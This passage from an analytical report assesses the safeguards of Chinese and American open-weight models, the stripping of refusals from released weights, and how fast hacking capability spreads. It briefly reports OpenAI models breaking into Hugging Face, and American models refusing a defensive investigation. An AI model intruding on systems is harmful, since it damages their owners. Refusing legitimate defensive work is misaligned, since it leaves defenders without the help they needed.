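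CAISI could separate these causes by running the same tests on the best American open model and a Chinese open model of similar ability, both without added filters. It could then test Chinese companies' own services with their filters on. If the Chinese models complied much more often in both cases, the hawks would have good evidence that the developer's country matters.

### Preparing for the spread

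An open model that refused every harmful request in testing would still not be safe, because anyone can remove the safeguards from open weights, as Ball pointed out in January 2025. AISI adds that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, fix weaknesses, cut off users or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options by publishing the weights. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact, so its results are a minimum estimate of the model's risk.

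Ball thought the benefits of open models would outweigh the risks until the models became capable of truly dangerous uses, such as large-scale autonomous cyberattacks. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk that a model's power mattered more than whether its weights were open. In early 2025 both considered existing models too weak to be dangerous, but a year and a half later it was much harder to argue that models were too weak for dangerous hacking.

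Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, 143 days after Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues describe the two models as similarly capable at hacking. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Heim and Huang's forecast has held up well here, although they wrote about falling costs and did not predict how long capabilities would take to spread.

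The delay was still useful. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. But each flaw still has to be fixed, and organisations have to install the fix. In July, AISI warned that defenders had only "a short window to prepare" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer, American models refused to help investigate, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to Axios. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offers free scans to open-source maintainers. A safeguard that blocks every request about hacking would also have blocked this defensive work.

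There was less evidence of harm than these scores might suggest. A security researcher told Axios in June that many of the AI-written attacks seen so far "just aren't that good", and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale. But in August, researchers reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. Biology may prove harder to defend than software, because a company can fix a flaw in its code within days, but a new vaccine takes much longer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused far fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

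### Verdict

The hawks were right that DeepSeek's 2025 models had much weaker safeguards than the best American ones. But some American models did almost as badly in early 2025, and nobody has shown that the developer's country was the cause. By late 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot had begun to delay or weaken dangerous models before release, as cooperation advocates had hoped, though with limited effect. Heim and Huang's forecast was the most accurate, because people could download hacking ability that Anthropic had held back for safety in less than five months.
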